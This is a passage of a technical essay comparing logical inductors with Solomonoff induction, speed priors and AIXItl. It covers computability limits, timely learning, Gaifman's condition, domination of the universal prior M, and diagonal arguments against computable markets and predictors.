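No other coherent probability assignment avoids this problem. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no coherent assignment over the sentences of Peano arithmetic is computable, or even semicomputable from below or above. Semicomputability doesn't help because the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to 1. Rising lower bounds for ¬φ therefore give falling upper bounds for φ, and a number with converging bounds on both sides is computable. The paper also constructs coherent assignments that are limit-computable, so Δ⁰₂ is the lowest level possible.

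Mercier and colleagues don't consider this good enough. They point out that statisticians also rely on limit results but usually know something about how fast their estimates converge, whereas a limit-computable probability comes with no such information. For finite beings, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". They want a computable probability function that learns logical relationships without knowing them all from the start. A logical inductor's daily beliefs fit that description, and they can be computable because they needn't be coherent on any particular day.

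### No computable waiting time

The price of every theorem approaches 1, but no computable function can bound how long this takes. This is Proposition 5.5.1 of *Logical Induction*, and it follows from the impossibility of S.

Suppose a program f took any sentence and returned a day such that, if the sentence is a theorem, its price stays above 3/4 from that day on. For other sentences, f could return any day. We could then build S as follows. Given φ, S calculates f(φ) and f(¬φ), starts from the later of the two days, and computes the prices of φ and ¬φ day by day until one of them is 3/4 or less. This must happen eventually because the two limiting prices add up to 1.

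If only the price of φ has dropped, φ isn't a theorem, so the answer is no. If only the price of ¬φ has dropped, ¬φ isn't a theorem, so the answer is yes. If both drop on the same day, neither is a theorem and either answer will do. Every provable sentence gets a yes and every refutable one gets a no, which is what S was supposed to do. So f can't exist.

The argument relies only on the prices being computable and coherent in the limit, so a better algorithm wouldn't help. No program can calculate how long to search for a proof either, for the same reason that none can calculate how long to wait for another program to halt.

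### Timely learning

A reasoner can also easily reach good beliefs about theorems in the limit. If it gives every sentence probability 0 until a proof of that sentence appears, and 1 afterwards, it ends up believing all the theorems and nothing else. Abram Demski published a more sophisticated algorithm in 2012 whose beliefs are coherent in the limit. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) objects that this algorithm might give a statement about a computation a reasonable probability only after running the computation, "which defeats the purpose". The case for logical inductors therefore depends on the probabilities they assign before a proof is found.

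The main result concerns sequences of theorems φ₁, φ₂, ... that a program can write down in polynomial time. Writing down a theorem may be far easier than proving it. For instance, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" takes little time to write for any n, but proving it may require running the program to the end. If the proof of φ₁ appears on day 1, that of φ₂ on day 10, that of φ₃ on day 100, and so on, the proof of φ₂₀ appears on day 10¹⁹.

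Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(φₙ) nevertheless approaches 1. A trader could wait for a day n on which φₙ costs less than 90 cents, buy one share, hold it until the proof appears, and then start again. It would never have more than $1 at risk and would gain at least 10 cents each time. If φₙ cost less than 90 cents on infinitely many days n, this trader would exploit the prices. So from some day on, φₙ costs at least 90 cents on day n, and the same argument works for any other price below $1.

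"Logical Induction" compares a logical inductor's trust in statements not yet proved to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas faster than Hardy could prove them, and once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust the next one without a proof.

The sentence considered on day n need not be the nth one. A program that can write φₙ in polynomial time can also write the sentence numbered n², so the price of that sentence on day n also approaches 1. A further theorem shows that the lowest price of φₙ from day n onwards approaches 1 as n grows, so the prices stay high afterwards.

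Logical inductors can also learn frequencies. Let the nth sentence be the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can calculate the digit by day n. Suppose also, though this is unproven, that no polynomial-time method, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out a subset of these digits in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10%. If it stayed near 15%, a trader could keep selling shares at 15 cents and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents per share. A sensible person would also give a probability of 10% for a digit she can't calculate.

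Garrabrant and colleagues say that beliefs like these are correct "in a timely manner". This means that for every margin ε > 0 there is a day N such that, on every later day n, the price of the nth sentence is within ε of the right value. The definition puts no limit on N, so a logical inductor could give the first 10¹⁰⁰ theorems in a sequence a price of 0 and still satisfy it.

A program also cannot calculate a suitable N from the program that writes the sequence. A sequence may repeat one theorem forever, and N is then a waiting time that no computable function can bound (Proposition 5.5.1). "Timely" therefore means that, over the sequence as a whole, prices eventually become accurate before proofs are found. It does not guarantee any particular price on a particular day for one theorem, or for a claim about the 87,653rd digit of π.

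### What computability rules out

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they or earlier writers have wanted from a reasoner about logic, and show that logical inductors have the first twelve. The thirteenth comes from the logician Haim Gaifman, who proposed in 1964 that confidence in a universal statement should approach certainty as the reasoner confirms more and more of its cases, eventually reaching every one. No computable method can have this property along with some of the others.

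In its strict form, Gaifman's condition requires the probability of "every number has property A" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that all the numbers up to n have it. Mercier and colleagues show that any coherent probability assignment over Peano arithmetic that meets this condition must give 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. The axioms prove or disprove each individual case that a program can check. If all the cases of a universal statement are true, any finite number of them together has probability 1, so by Gaifman's condition the universal statement does too. The same reasoning then applies to statements with two quantifiers, three, and so on.

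Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define which sentences of arithmetic are true. Therefore, no probability assignment that satisfies Gaifman's condition is at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy, including Δ⁰₂. Gaifman and Marc Snir suggested requiring definability only for the probabilities of simple empirical statements, treating the truths of arithmetic as given. Mercier and colleagues reply that this removes the reason for including arithmetic in the language. The suggestion also doesn't help with logical uncertainty, where the statements in doubt are arithmetical.

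Will Sawin and Abram Demski considered a weaker demand, which applies only to Π⁰₁ sentences. These have the form "for every n, ...", where a program can check the condition for each n. Goldbach's conjecture is an example. The twin prime conjecture is a Π⁰₂ sentence, because it says that *for every* m *there is* a pair of twin primes above m. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) gives their result. If a computable method's probabilities converge to 1 on true Π⁰₁ sentences and satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, then some short, true Π⁰₂ sentences get arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

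A self-referential sentence shows why. Let Pₙ be the method's probabilities on day n. Because they are computable, arithmetic can describe them, and a standard technique of Gödel's produces a sentence χ that says:

for every k, there is a day n after day k on which Pₙ(χ) < 1/k.

Suppose χ is false. Then for some k, Pₙ(χ) is at least 1/k on every day after day k. This is a true Π⁰₁ sentence, so its probability converges to 1. But it implies that χ is false, so the probability of χ must converge to 0 and eventually fall below 1/k, which is a contradiction. So χ is true. Its probability therefore comes arbitrarily close to 0, and since the probabilities converge, the method assigns this true sentence a limiting probability of 0.

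The distribution over sentences that Hutter and co-authors proposed in 2013 satisfies Gaifman's condition and also avoids certainty about sentences that the axioms don't settle. As a result, no computable method can approximate it, so it fails even Leike and Hutter's minimum standard of limit computability.

Logical inductors are computable but don't satisfy Gaifman's condition. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞(φ) is below 1 for every sentence the axioms don't prove and above 0 for every sentence they don't refute. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable in Peano arithmetic, its price will never approach 1, even though the price of each individual case will. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is an actual example. For each n, the axioms prove that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction, and the price of the nth such sentence on day n approaches 1. But by Gödel's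 theorem, the axioms can't prove the general statement that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction, so the price of that statement has a limit below 1.

This is a loss, since most mathematicians who use the axioms are confident that they are consistent. It still seems better than the alternative, because a reasoner that is unsure of a true sentence can accept it later, while one that gives it probability 0 can't update on it in the usual way. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) similarly describes avoiding extreme probabilities as a condition for learning from new evidence. The evidence can also be empirical. If the language includes symbols for the bits of an observed sequence, and the axioms don't constrain those bits, the limiting beliefs also predict them and dominate M.

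## The limiting beliefs of a logical inductor and the Solomonoff prior

A logical inductor can predict bits if its language contains symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, ... that the axioms never mention. We can read bₙ as the sentence "the nth bit is 1". The probability of a string is then the price of a conjunction, which for 01101 is

¬b₁ ∧ b₂ ∧ b₃ ∧ ¬b₄ ∧ b₅.

Let P∞(x) be the limiting price of the conjunction for the string x. Because the limiting beliefs are coherent, P∞(x0) and P∞(x1) add to exactly P∞(x). P∞ is therefore a probability measure on bit sequences, whereas M is only a semimeasure.

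The axioms can't refute any of these conjunctions, so each has a positive limiting price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a lower limit on that price, which they call an Occam bound (Theorem 4.6.4). For every sentence φ that the axioms don't refute,

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is the length of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. Likewise, P∞(φ) is at most 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)) for every sentence the axioms don't prove.

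The proof uses a series of traders, where trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of φ when the price is below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1). Trader k spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on each sentence φ, and at most $1 in total. If no constant C worked, then for every k some unrefuted sentence would be cheap enough for trader k to buy all k + 1 shares, which might be worth $1 each. A single trader could then exploit the prices by running trader 4 at half size, trader 16 at a quarter, trader 64 at an eighth, and so on. It would never risk more than $1, but its possible gains would be about $2, $4, $8 and so on without limit.

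For long strings, the Occam bound is weak. A program that prints exactly n zeros and stops must specify n, which usually takes at least log₂ n bits, so the bound falls towards zero as n grows. M does better because a program that prints zeros forever counts towards M's probability for every n. Theorem 4.6.3, uniform non-dogmatism, gives P∞ the same advantage. If a program can list sentences φ₁, φ₂, ... that are jointly consistent with the axioms, then there is an ε > 0 such that P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε for every n. Taking φₙ to be "the first n bits are 0" shows that P∞ gives positive probability to an endless run of zeros.

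The theorem also covers theories with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, the limiting beliefs assign a probability above zero to all of its axioms being true together. That probability would be zero if the limiting beliefs treated each axiom as an independent coin toss.

### Why the limiting beliefs dominate M

Theorem 4.6.5 states that for some constant C > 0,

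P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x) for every string x.

Traders can't compute M(x), but they can compute lower bounds on it. On day n, a trader runs the approximation of M for a number of steps that is polynomial in n, so its lower bound for each string rises towards M(x) over time. A program that needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to print x won't affect the bound until a very late day, but this delay doesn't affect the theorem, which is only about the limit.

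Trader k starts with $1 and buys shares in x when their price is less than 1/(2(k + 1)) of the current lower bound on M(x). For trader 9, this fraction is a twentieth, so if the lower bound is 1/100, it buys at prices below 1/2,000 of a dollar. If the bits followed M, each of these shares would be worth at least 1/100 of a dollar on average, or more than twenty times its price. So once trader 9 has spent 50 cents, its shares have an average value of at least $10 under M. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the shares must pay at least $10 on some sequence of bits. The axioms don't exclude any sequence of bits, so this gain is possible.

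If no constant C worked, then for every k some string would stay underpriced. Trader k would either spend 50 cents or keep buying shares in that string forever, and either way the average value of its shares would reach k + 1 dollars. Combining the traders as before gives a single trader that exploits the prices.

The proof depends on the estimates of M never exceeding M. If they could overshoot and fall back later, a trader might spend its whole dollar on strings that only looked underpriced.

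### The bound on log loss

Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

−log₂ P∞(x) ≤ −log₂ M(x) + log₂(1/C).

If C were 1/1,024, P∞'s total log loss on a string of any length would be at most 10 bits more than M's. M's loss is at most about K(μ) bits more than that of any computable measure μ, so P∞'s would be at most about K(μ) + 10 bits more. The bound on expected squared errors also carries over to P∞, with log₂(1/C) added to K(μ), because its proof needs only domination. The theorem gives no value for C, which depends on the logical inductor and on the universal machine that defines M.

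### Complete extensions of arithmetic

P∞ dominates M, but M does not dominate P∞. Theorem 4.6.6 states that for any constant C, there is a string x with P∞(x) > C · M(x).

We can see this using complete extensions of Peano arithmetic. A complete extension is a consistent theory that contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic and, for each sentence φ of arithmetic, either φ or ¬φ. If we number the sentences, we can write a complete extension as a sequence of bits in which the nth bit is 1 if the theory contains the nth sentence and 0 otherwise. A program can list the conditions such a sequence must satisfy. For example, the bit for every theorem is 1, and the bits for φ and ¬φ differ. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, some sequence satisfies all these conditions, and axioms that never mention b₁, b₂, ... can't rule it out. By Theorem 4.6.3, P∞ therefore assigns positive probability to the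 set of complete extensions.

M gives the set of complete extensions probability zero. Suppose instead that a universal machine fed random bits printed a complete extension 10% of the time. As k grows, the total M-probability of the k-bit strings that begin some complete extension falls towards 10%, so we can choose a k for which it is at most 12%. There are finitely many such strings, so some program contains a list of them, even if nobody knows which program.

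To answer a question about a sentence, this program runs the universal machine on all inputs in parallel. It collects the outputs that begin with a string on the list and are long enough to include the bit for that sentence. It stops when their total probability reaches 8%, which must happen because the complete extensions alone have 10%. Then it gives the answer with the larger share of that probability.

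If the program answered no to a theorem, outputs with a total probability of at least 4% would have the wrong bit, and none of them could be a complete extension. The complete extensions would then have a probability of at most 12% − 4% = 8%, but they have 10%. So the program answers yes to every theorem and, by the same reasoning, no to every refutable sentence. By the diagonal argument in the previous section, no program can do this. The proof works for any positive probability in place of 10% if the other figures are scaled in proportion.

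The total M-probability of the n-bit strings that begin a complete extension therefore goes to zero as n grows, while their total probability under P∞ stays above a fixed positive number. So no constant multiple of M is at least as large as P∞ on all these strings. The detailed proof in *Logical Induction* applies the same majority vote to a related set of sequences that separate programs that output 0 from programs that output 1.

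### Why a computable procedure can outdo M

A logical inductor's limiting beliefs outdo the incomputable prior M, but the computable procedure produces only the daily prices P₁, P₂, and so on, none of which dominates M. Garrabrant and colleagues allow only finitely many nonzero prices a day, so all sufficiently long strings have probability 0 on day n, whereas M gives every string a positive probability.

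Domination can't depend on the prices on any particular day, because the logical induction criterion allows mistakes on finitely many days (Theorem 4.6.1). For example, setting every price on day 23 to zero wouldn't change the limiting beliefs.

The limit P∞ isn't computable, and unlike M it can't even be approximated from below. M dominates every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, so if P∞ were one of them, M would dominate it. P∞ can dominate M without being dominated by it because P∞ belongs to the larger class of limit-computable measures.

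Outdoing M in this sense is also fairly easy. A machine with a halting oracle can build a complete extension by going through the sentences in order and answering yes to each one that is consistent with its earlier answers. The resulting sequence is limit-computable. An equal mixture of M and this sequence dominates M, and M doesn't dominate the mixture. Theorems 4.6.5 and 4.6.6 are therefore only weak evidence that a logical inductor is a better predictor of bits than Solomonoff induction. They do show that a system designed for reasoning about logic predicts bits at least as well in the limit.

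### Forecasts on day n

The bound on log loss doesn't apply to a predictor that has to forecast the nth bit on day n. Its total log loss on x equals −log₂ P(x) only if all its forecasts come from the same distribution P. If each forecast comes from a different day's prices, their product isn't P∞(x), so Theorem 4.6.5 doesn't apply.

No computable schedule of forecasts can satisfy the bound. For any such schedule, by Putnam's diagonal argument, there is a computable sequence on which the forecasts never assign the actual next bit a probability above 0.6. Their loss is at least 0.73 bits per symbol, or more than 700,000 bits after a million symbols, while P∞'s total loss on the same sequence stays below a fixed limit.

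Early forecasts may not make sense as probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where the price of ψ on day 17 is 0.01 and the price of "φ and ψ" is 0.12, so the probability of φ given ψ would be 1,200%. They cap conditional probabilities at 1. They also prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives another logical inductor, though its early beliefs may be just as poor.

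A logical inductor also has a narrower guarantee for its forecasts on day n. If a polynomial-time program generates the bits and the deductive process lists each bit after it appears, then the sentences that correctly state each bit are theorems that a program can write down in polynomial time. By the result on timely learning, the price on day n of the correct statement about the nth bit approaches $1 as n grows.

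### Applying the universal prior to logic

Solomonoff induction can perhaps reason about logic, just as a logical inductor can predict bits. *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (cousin_it, 2018) revived an idea of Abram Demski's for doing this. A program searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic. Whenever it proves the Nth sentence, we update the universal prior on the Nth bit being 1, and whenever it refutes the Nth sentence, we update on that bit being 0. Each update also changes the probabilities of the other bits, which we use as probabilities for the undecided sentences.

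The post predicted that these probabilities would become accurate long before the search found proofs, because the universal prior can learn any computable regularity. Vanessa Kosoy asked for a proof of that claim, and cousin_it retracted it. The usual error bounds for M don't prove the claim, because they apply only when the whole sequence comes from a computable source. The majority-vote argument shows that this condition fails here. Because the argument uses only the bits for theorems and refutable sentences, it shows that M gives probability zero to the set of all sequences that agree with every proof and refutation. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar point about conditioning M on more axioms of Peano arithmetic each day. The probability of the axioms so far goes to zero, so the conditional probabilities "may misbehave".

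### Predicting selected bits

Kosoy cited the closest known result to the post's claim, which is in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011). The paper's basic example is a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits are arbitrary. The repeated bits are easy to learn to predict. A more practical example is a stream of images of written characters, each followed by the correct label. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no computable distribution describes the images.

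Suppose a program that always halts reads the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit correctly or abstains. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized version of M gives the program's predictions a probability that approaches 1.

The proof relies on the rule being computable, which lets a machine detect the first bit that breaks it and halt there. The M-probability of a correct prefix followed by a wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times the probability of printing exactly that string and halting. Printing the same string with the correct last bit and halting is about equally probable, since a program only has to flip that bit. Along any infinite sequence, programs that print exactly the first n bits and halt account for a vanishing share of M as n grows, so the probability of the wrong bit goes to zero.

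Normalization usually makes little difference to results about M, but it is essential here. For some sequences of repeated bits, most programs that fit the data stop printing at certain points. Without normalization, M's probability for the correct bit then stays above some positive constant but doesn't converge to 1.

The last step of the proof relies on a result that Lattimore and colleagues cite as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report that they couldn't find a public version. They give a different proof that also shows how fast the errors shrink, where the error on a bit is the probability that normalized M gives to the wrong value.

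| What a k-bit program determines | Bound on errors |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence | Total error at most k ln 2 plus a constant |
| Selected bits | Total squared error bounded, but the bound is exponential in k |
| Labels, computed within a fixed time bound | Total squared error bounded by a polynomial in k |

Lattimore and colleagues had suggested that the total error on selected bits might be at most proportional to the complexity of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that this is false even for the rule "every second bit is 0". The total error on sequences that obey this rule can exceed any fixed limit, but only for very long sequences. They don't know whether the exponential bound on squared errors can be improved to a polynomial one.

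### Relations between undecided sentences

The theorem on selected bits assumes that the predictor has seen all earlier bits, but in the proposal for logic, many earlier sentences are still undecided. Kosoy gives the example of a computable rule that makes two future bits equal. Solomonoff induction will learn to predict the later bit once it has seen the earlier one, but no known theorem shows that it gives both bits the same probability beforehand. A reasoner about logic often needs to assign equal probabilities in this way, for instance when two sentences are equivalent and neither has a proof yet.

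Logical inductors do have such a guarantee. The slow program from earlier always outputs 0, 1 or 2, so for each input n, exactly one of the sentences "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of the three prices on day n approaches $1, even if nobody can tell which sentence is true. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three together, as in the earlier example with φ and ¬φ. The same holds for any linear relationship that a polynomial-time program can write down. For example, if exactly three of seven sentences are true, the seven prices will eventually add up to about $3.

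Wei Dai raised a different problem in the comments on cousin_it's post. A short program could search through all proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, print the correct bit for every sentence it settled, and toss a coin for the rest. This program would fit every bit that a realistic proof search could supply, so the posterior would consist almost entirely of programs like it. Its coin tosses would ignore logical relationships, so it would label both φ and ¬φ true a quarter of the time. If the real search ever passed 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, a similar program with a higher limit would dominate the posterior instead.

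Scott Garrabrant argued in the same discussion that the problem comes from how Bayesian updating combines hypotheses. Suppose every even bit is 1 and the odd bits follow no computable pattern. We add an incomputable hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly to the mixture. Each odd bit doubles its weight relative to hypotheses that treat the odd bits as coin tosses, so it soon dominates the mixture. It then gives the next even bit a 90% probability of being 0. This mistake reduces its weight by a factor of ten relative to hypotheses that gave a 1 probability 100%, but four more odd bits are enough to make up for that. This can repeat forever, so the mixture never settles on the rule for even bits.

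Adding traders to a logical inductor can't do this kind of damage. A trader that bets only on the even bits would profit from every such forecast, and the logical induction criterion rules out prices that let it profit without limit.

cousin_it replied that this is an objection to Bayesian reasoning in general, and that any good method should be at least approximately Bayesian. Garrabrant answered that it applies only when the prior gives the real world probability zero. This seems to me the decisive point for logic, because M gives probability zero to the set of sequences that agree with every proof and refutation. It doesn't prove that the proposal fails, since M's hypotheses have special properties that an arbitrary mixture lacks, and the theorem on selected bits relies on them.

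### Time-limited versions

cousin_it suggested replacing the universal prior with a speed prior if slow programs turned out to dominate. Wei Dai's program would then lose almost all its weight. It has to go through roughly 2^(10¹⁰⁰) candidate proofs, which under S_Kt costs it as much as 10¹⁰⁰ extra bits of program. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, warned that rewarding speed alone would favor a lookup table of stored answers. Speed priors also penalize length, but nobody in the discussion proved that one would give sensible probabilities to undecided sentences.

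In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2015) described an earlier method that used short, time-limited random programs to predict the output of a slower program, and called it a failed attempt. In a later post, Garrabrant gives a case in which certain outputs should have a 1/3 probability of being 1, but the method assigns 4/9 or 5/9. The programs that come to dominate copy or reverse answers they gave earlier, before they had time to compute the relevant facts. A program that gives the correct probability of 1/3 scores worse because the method scores each program on its whole record, including its early guesses.

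## How time limits work in speed priors, AIXItl and logical inductors

Speed priors, AIXItl and logical inductors all measure a reasoner against programs with limited computing time. For a speed prior, these programs print the data. For AIXItl, they choose actions, and for a logical inductor, they are traders.

| | Speed priors | AIXItl | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No cutoff, but weight falls as running time grows | l bits and t steps per cycle | Polynomial time in n to write the orders for day n |
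| Rivals | Every program that prints the data | Programs within the limits that have a short enough proof of validity | Every polynomial-time trader |
| How rivals count | A prior weight that penalizes length and time | A self-rating, with a proof that it is never too high | A betting record |
| Cost of the reasoner | At most exponential (S_Fast) or doubly exponential (S_Kt), but not polynomial | About t · 2^l steps per cycle, after a much longer proof search | Computable, but not in polynomial time |
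| Guarantee | Finite bound on errors or loss after n symbols | Finite: a rating at least as high as any rival's in every cycle | Limit: no trader gains without limit |

The three methods also differ in how they combine their candidate programs or traders. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* distinguishes a weighted majority, in which many programs contribute to each decision, from a "best vote", in which one program determines it. A speed prior uses a weighted majority, and AIXItl uses a best vote. A logical inductor looks for prices at which the traders' combined orders earn almost nothing, so it fits neither category.

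In all three cases, the reasoner uses more computing time than its rivals may use.

### Why a good predictor must be slower than its sources

For prediction, a version of Putnam's diagonal argument that keeps track of running time shows that this is unavoidable.

Suppose a predictor P takes at most n³ steps to predict the nth symbol. We build a sequence by repeatedly running P on the symbols so far and adding whichever symbol P assigns the lower probability, or 1 if there is a tie. Producing the first n symbols takes about 1³ + 2³ + ... + n³ steps, which is roughly n⁴/4, plus some bookkeeping. So a polynomial-time program can print the sequence. If we always guess the symbol P assigns the higher probability, or 0 if there is a tie, every guess is wrong.

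If the program that prints this sequence is 100 bits long and takes n⁴ steps, S_Kt makes at most 100 + 4 log₂ n errors on it. In the first million symbols, S_Kt therefore makes at most about 180 errors, whereas P makes a million. The same argument works for any other polynomial, so no polynomial-time predictor can match S_Kt on all polynomial-time sequences.

Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time program can even approximate S_Kt or S_Fast. Suppose a polynomial-time program computed S_Kt to within 10%, and we built the opposite sequence by always choosing the symbol that its estimates make less likely. S_Kt would then give each symbol in the sequence a probability of at most 0.55. But under the same assumptions about program length and time, S_Kt's error bound allows this only about 210 times in the first million symbols.

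This is consistent with the earlier result that S_Fast takes polynomial time on sequences that a polynomial-time program prints, because the exponent depends on the sequence. If a program prints the sequence in n³ steps, the method of Filan and colleagues needs up to about n⁷ log n steps to evaluate both possible next symbols. No polynomial-time program prints the sequence that contradicts S_Fast at every step, because S_Fast would learn to predict any sequence that such a program prints.

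Vovk's predictor, which does run in polynomial time, follows the same pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that it covers sources that need up to n² steps and itself takes n⁵ steps per forecast. The opposite sequence then needs about n⁶ steps, so the predictor doesn't cover it.

For agents, Hutter describes the best conceivable result as an agent that takes t steps per cycle and is at least as intelligent as every other agent that takes t steps. He suggests that such an agent may not exist, by analogy with the fact that no computable measure is universal among the computable measures, but he doesn't prove this. AIXItl exceeds the limit of t steps by a factor of 2^l. Its program is fairly short, since its length grows only like log(l · t · l_P). With l = 100, t = 10⁶ and l_P = 1,000, this logarithm is about 37 bits, plus a constant for the algorithm itself. For large enough l, AIXItl therefore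 stays within the length limit and exceeds only the time limit.

### The diagonal argument for markets

Logical inductors need a different argument, because a trader doesn't have to predict anything and a market can lose money on some bets without being exploitable.

If a program can compute a market's prices, then for each day n we can use Gödel's technique to write a sentence χₙ in arithmetic meaning "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". A trader runs the market's program to find the price of χₙ before placing an order. It buys one share if the price is below 50 cents, since χₙ is then true, and otherwise sells one, since χₙ is then false.

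If the price is 30 cents, the trader buys a share worth $1 and gains 70 cents. If the price is 80 cents, it sells a worthless share and gains 80 cents. Its smallest gain is 50 cents, when the price is exactly 50 cents.

A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. These orders meet that requirement because the trader works out whether to buy or sell before writing its order, so the order is a constant that doesn't depend on the posted price.

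To exploit the market, the trader must also limit its risk. It makes one bet at a time and waits for the deductive process to settle it before making another. Every bet is eventually settled, because the price can be proved by tracing the market's program. Until then, the trader could lose at most 50 cents on the bet in any plausible world. After a thousand bets it has gained at least $500, and it can continue forever. So for every computable market, there is a computable trader that exploits it.

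If the market's program runs in polynomial time, this trader can also run in polynomial time. Checking whether a bet has been settled might be slow, but the trader can run the deductive process for n steps on day n and learn the result late. A market with polynomial-time prices therefore can't be a logical inductor.

This argument doesn't apply to the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, which cuts off any trader that exceeds its polynomial time limit. A trader that tries to repeat the whole search for prices doesn't finish in time and makes no trade. Without the cutoff, the algorithm would have to run the trader to find the prices, the trader would have to run the algorithm to write its order, and neither would finish.

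Polynomial-time traders can still react to the posted price of χₙ. If it were below 45 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by buying on those days, since the sentence would be true. If it were above 55 cents on infinitely many days, another could profit by selling. The same argument works for any margin around 50 cents, so the price of χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues call this paradox resistance. At a price of 49.99 cents the sentence is true, and someone who knew the exact price in advance could gain 50.01 cents by buying a share. The continuity rule keeps traders that react to the posted price from exploiting this.

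A logical inductor can also learn about its own prices, but only with limited precision. The sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is between 40 and 60 cents" eventually gets a price near $1 when it is true and near $0 when it is false, except when the price of φₙ is very close to 40 or 60 cents.

All this weakens the comparison with a Dutch book. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit against an ideal Bayesian with coherent probabilities, but a logical inductor is protected only from traders that have less computing time than it uses. A trader with enough computing time to rerun the inductor's calculations can take at least 50 cents from it again and again.

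### How finite the guarantees are

The speed priors' bounds apply after any number of symbols, although they contain constants that depend on the source. AIXItl's theorem applies from the first cycle but only compares programs' ratings. The logical induction criterion doesn't bound the error on any particular day.

The particular algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does imply a finite bound on how much money each trader can make. The trading firm gains less than $1 in total, and its copies of traders can't lose more than $2 between them. If the firm holds trader k with a budget of b dollars at a weight of 2^(−k−b), that copy can gain at most

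3 · 2^(k+b) dollars.

Suppose trader 10 has a budget of $1 and buys shares in theorems priced below 90 cents, one share at a time. Its gains can't exceed $6,144, and it makes at least 10 cents whenever a proof appears, so it can complete at most 61,440 such trades.

This limits the number of trades, not the number of days. The trader may wait 10¹² days for its first proof, ignoring every other underpriced theorem in the meantime. The bound is therefore consistent with the earlier result that no computable function limits how long a theorem's price can stay low.

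The bound is also enormous for most traders. The algorithm goes through all programs in turn, so a trader with a 100-bit program might be around number 2¹⁰⁰ on the list. It would make its first trade on day 2¹⁰⁰, and its gains could reach about 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ dollars. By comparison, a 100-bit program that prints a sequence in n² steps limits S_Kt to about 140 errors in the first million symbols.

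### Whether computability is the real difference

Solomonoff induction has computable versions, which limit the complexity of the programs, and logical induction has incomputable versions, which remove the time limit from the traders. For this reason, a commenter in an online discussion objected that the common description of Solomonoff induction as incomputable and logical induction as computable is misleading.

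The diagonal argument for markets supports the second half of this objection, because it shows that a market no computable trader can exploit is incomputable. A machine with a halting oracle could run such a market using the same algorithm as before. Instead of cutting off a slow trader, it would use the oracle to check whether the trader will ever finish writing its order for that day. An ordinary machine can compute in the limit whatever a machine with a halting oracle can compute, so each day's prices would be limit-computable, like M's predictions.

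| Subject | Rivals with limited time | All computable rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Bit sequences | Speed priors: computable | M's predictions: limit-computable |
| Logic | Logical inductors: daily prices computable | Market with a halting oracle: daily prices limit-computable |

Another commenter asked whether the unrestricted market would be trivial. A trader with a halting oracle could find out at once whether any sentence was provable, and might push every price to its final value. But removing the time limit doesn't give traders an oracle, since they must still be computable. Even an all-knowing trader with a limited budget wouldn't correct every price on the first day, because the criterion rules out only unlimited gains.

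Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time as the limit because it makes the proofs convenient. They note that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster.

The objection is right that computability alone doesn't separate the two approaches, but a time limit affects them differently. If a program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to print a string, S_Kt permanently reduces the program's weight for that string by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A trader can run any program for n steps on day n, so the limit only delays it until day 2¹⁰⁰⁰ at the latest, when it can finish running this program and bet on the result. This is why a logical inductor's limiting beliefs dominate M even though its traders all run in polynomial time. S_Kt doesn't dominate M, because the weight it gives to the first n symbols of any infinite sequence falls to zero as n grows. This advantage applies only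 to the limiting beliefs and doesn't make a logical inductor's forecasts on day n any better than a speed prior's.

### Traders and predicting experts

In prediction theory, an expert is a forecaster whose advice a learner combines with that of others. The hypotheses in a Solomonoff-style mixture are experts that must give a probability for every symbol. Each expert's weight depends on how well it has predicted all the symbols so far, which is how an expert could spoil the forecasts for the even bits in Garrabrant's example.

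A trader doesn't need a view about most of the world, and it can make money even from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two sentences φ and ψ where the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither sentence on its own. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 together and the trader has gained at least $5, whichever sentence is true.

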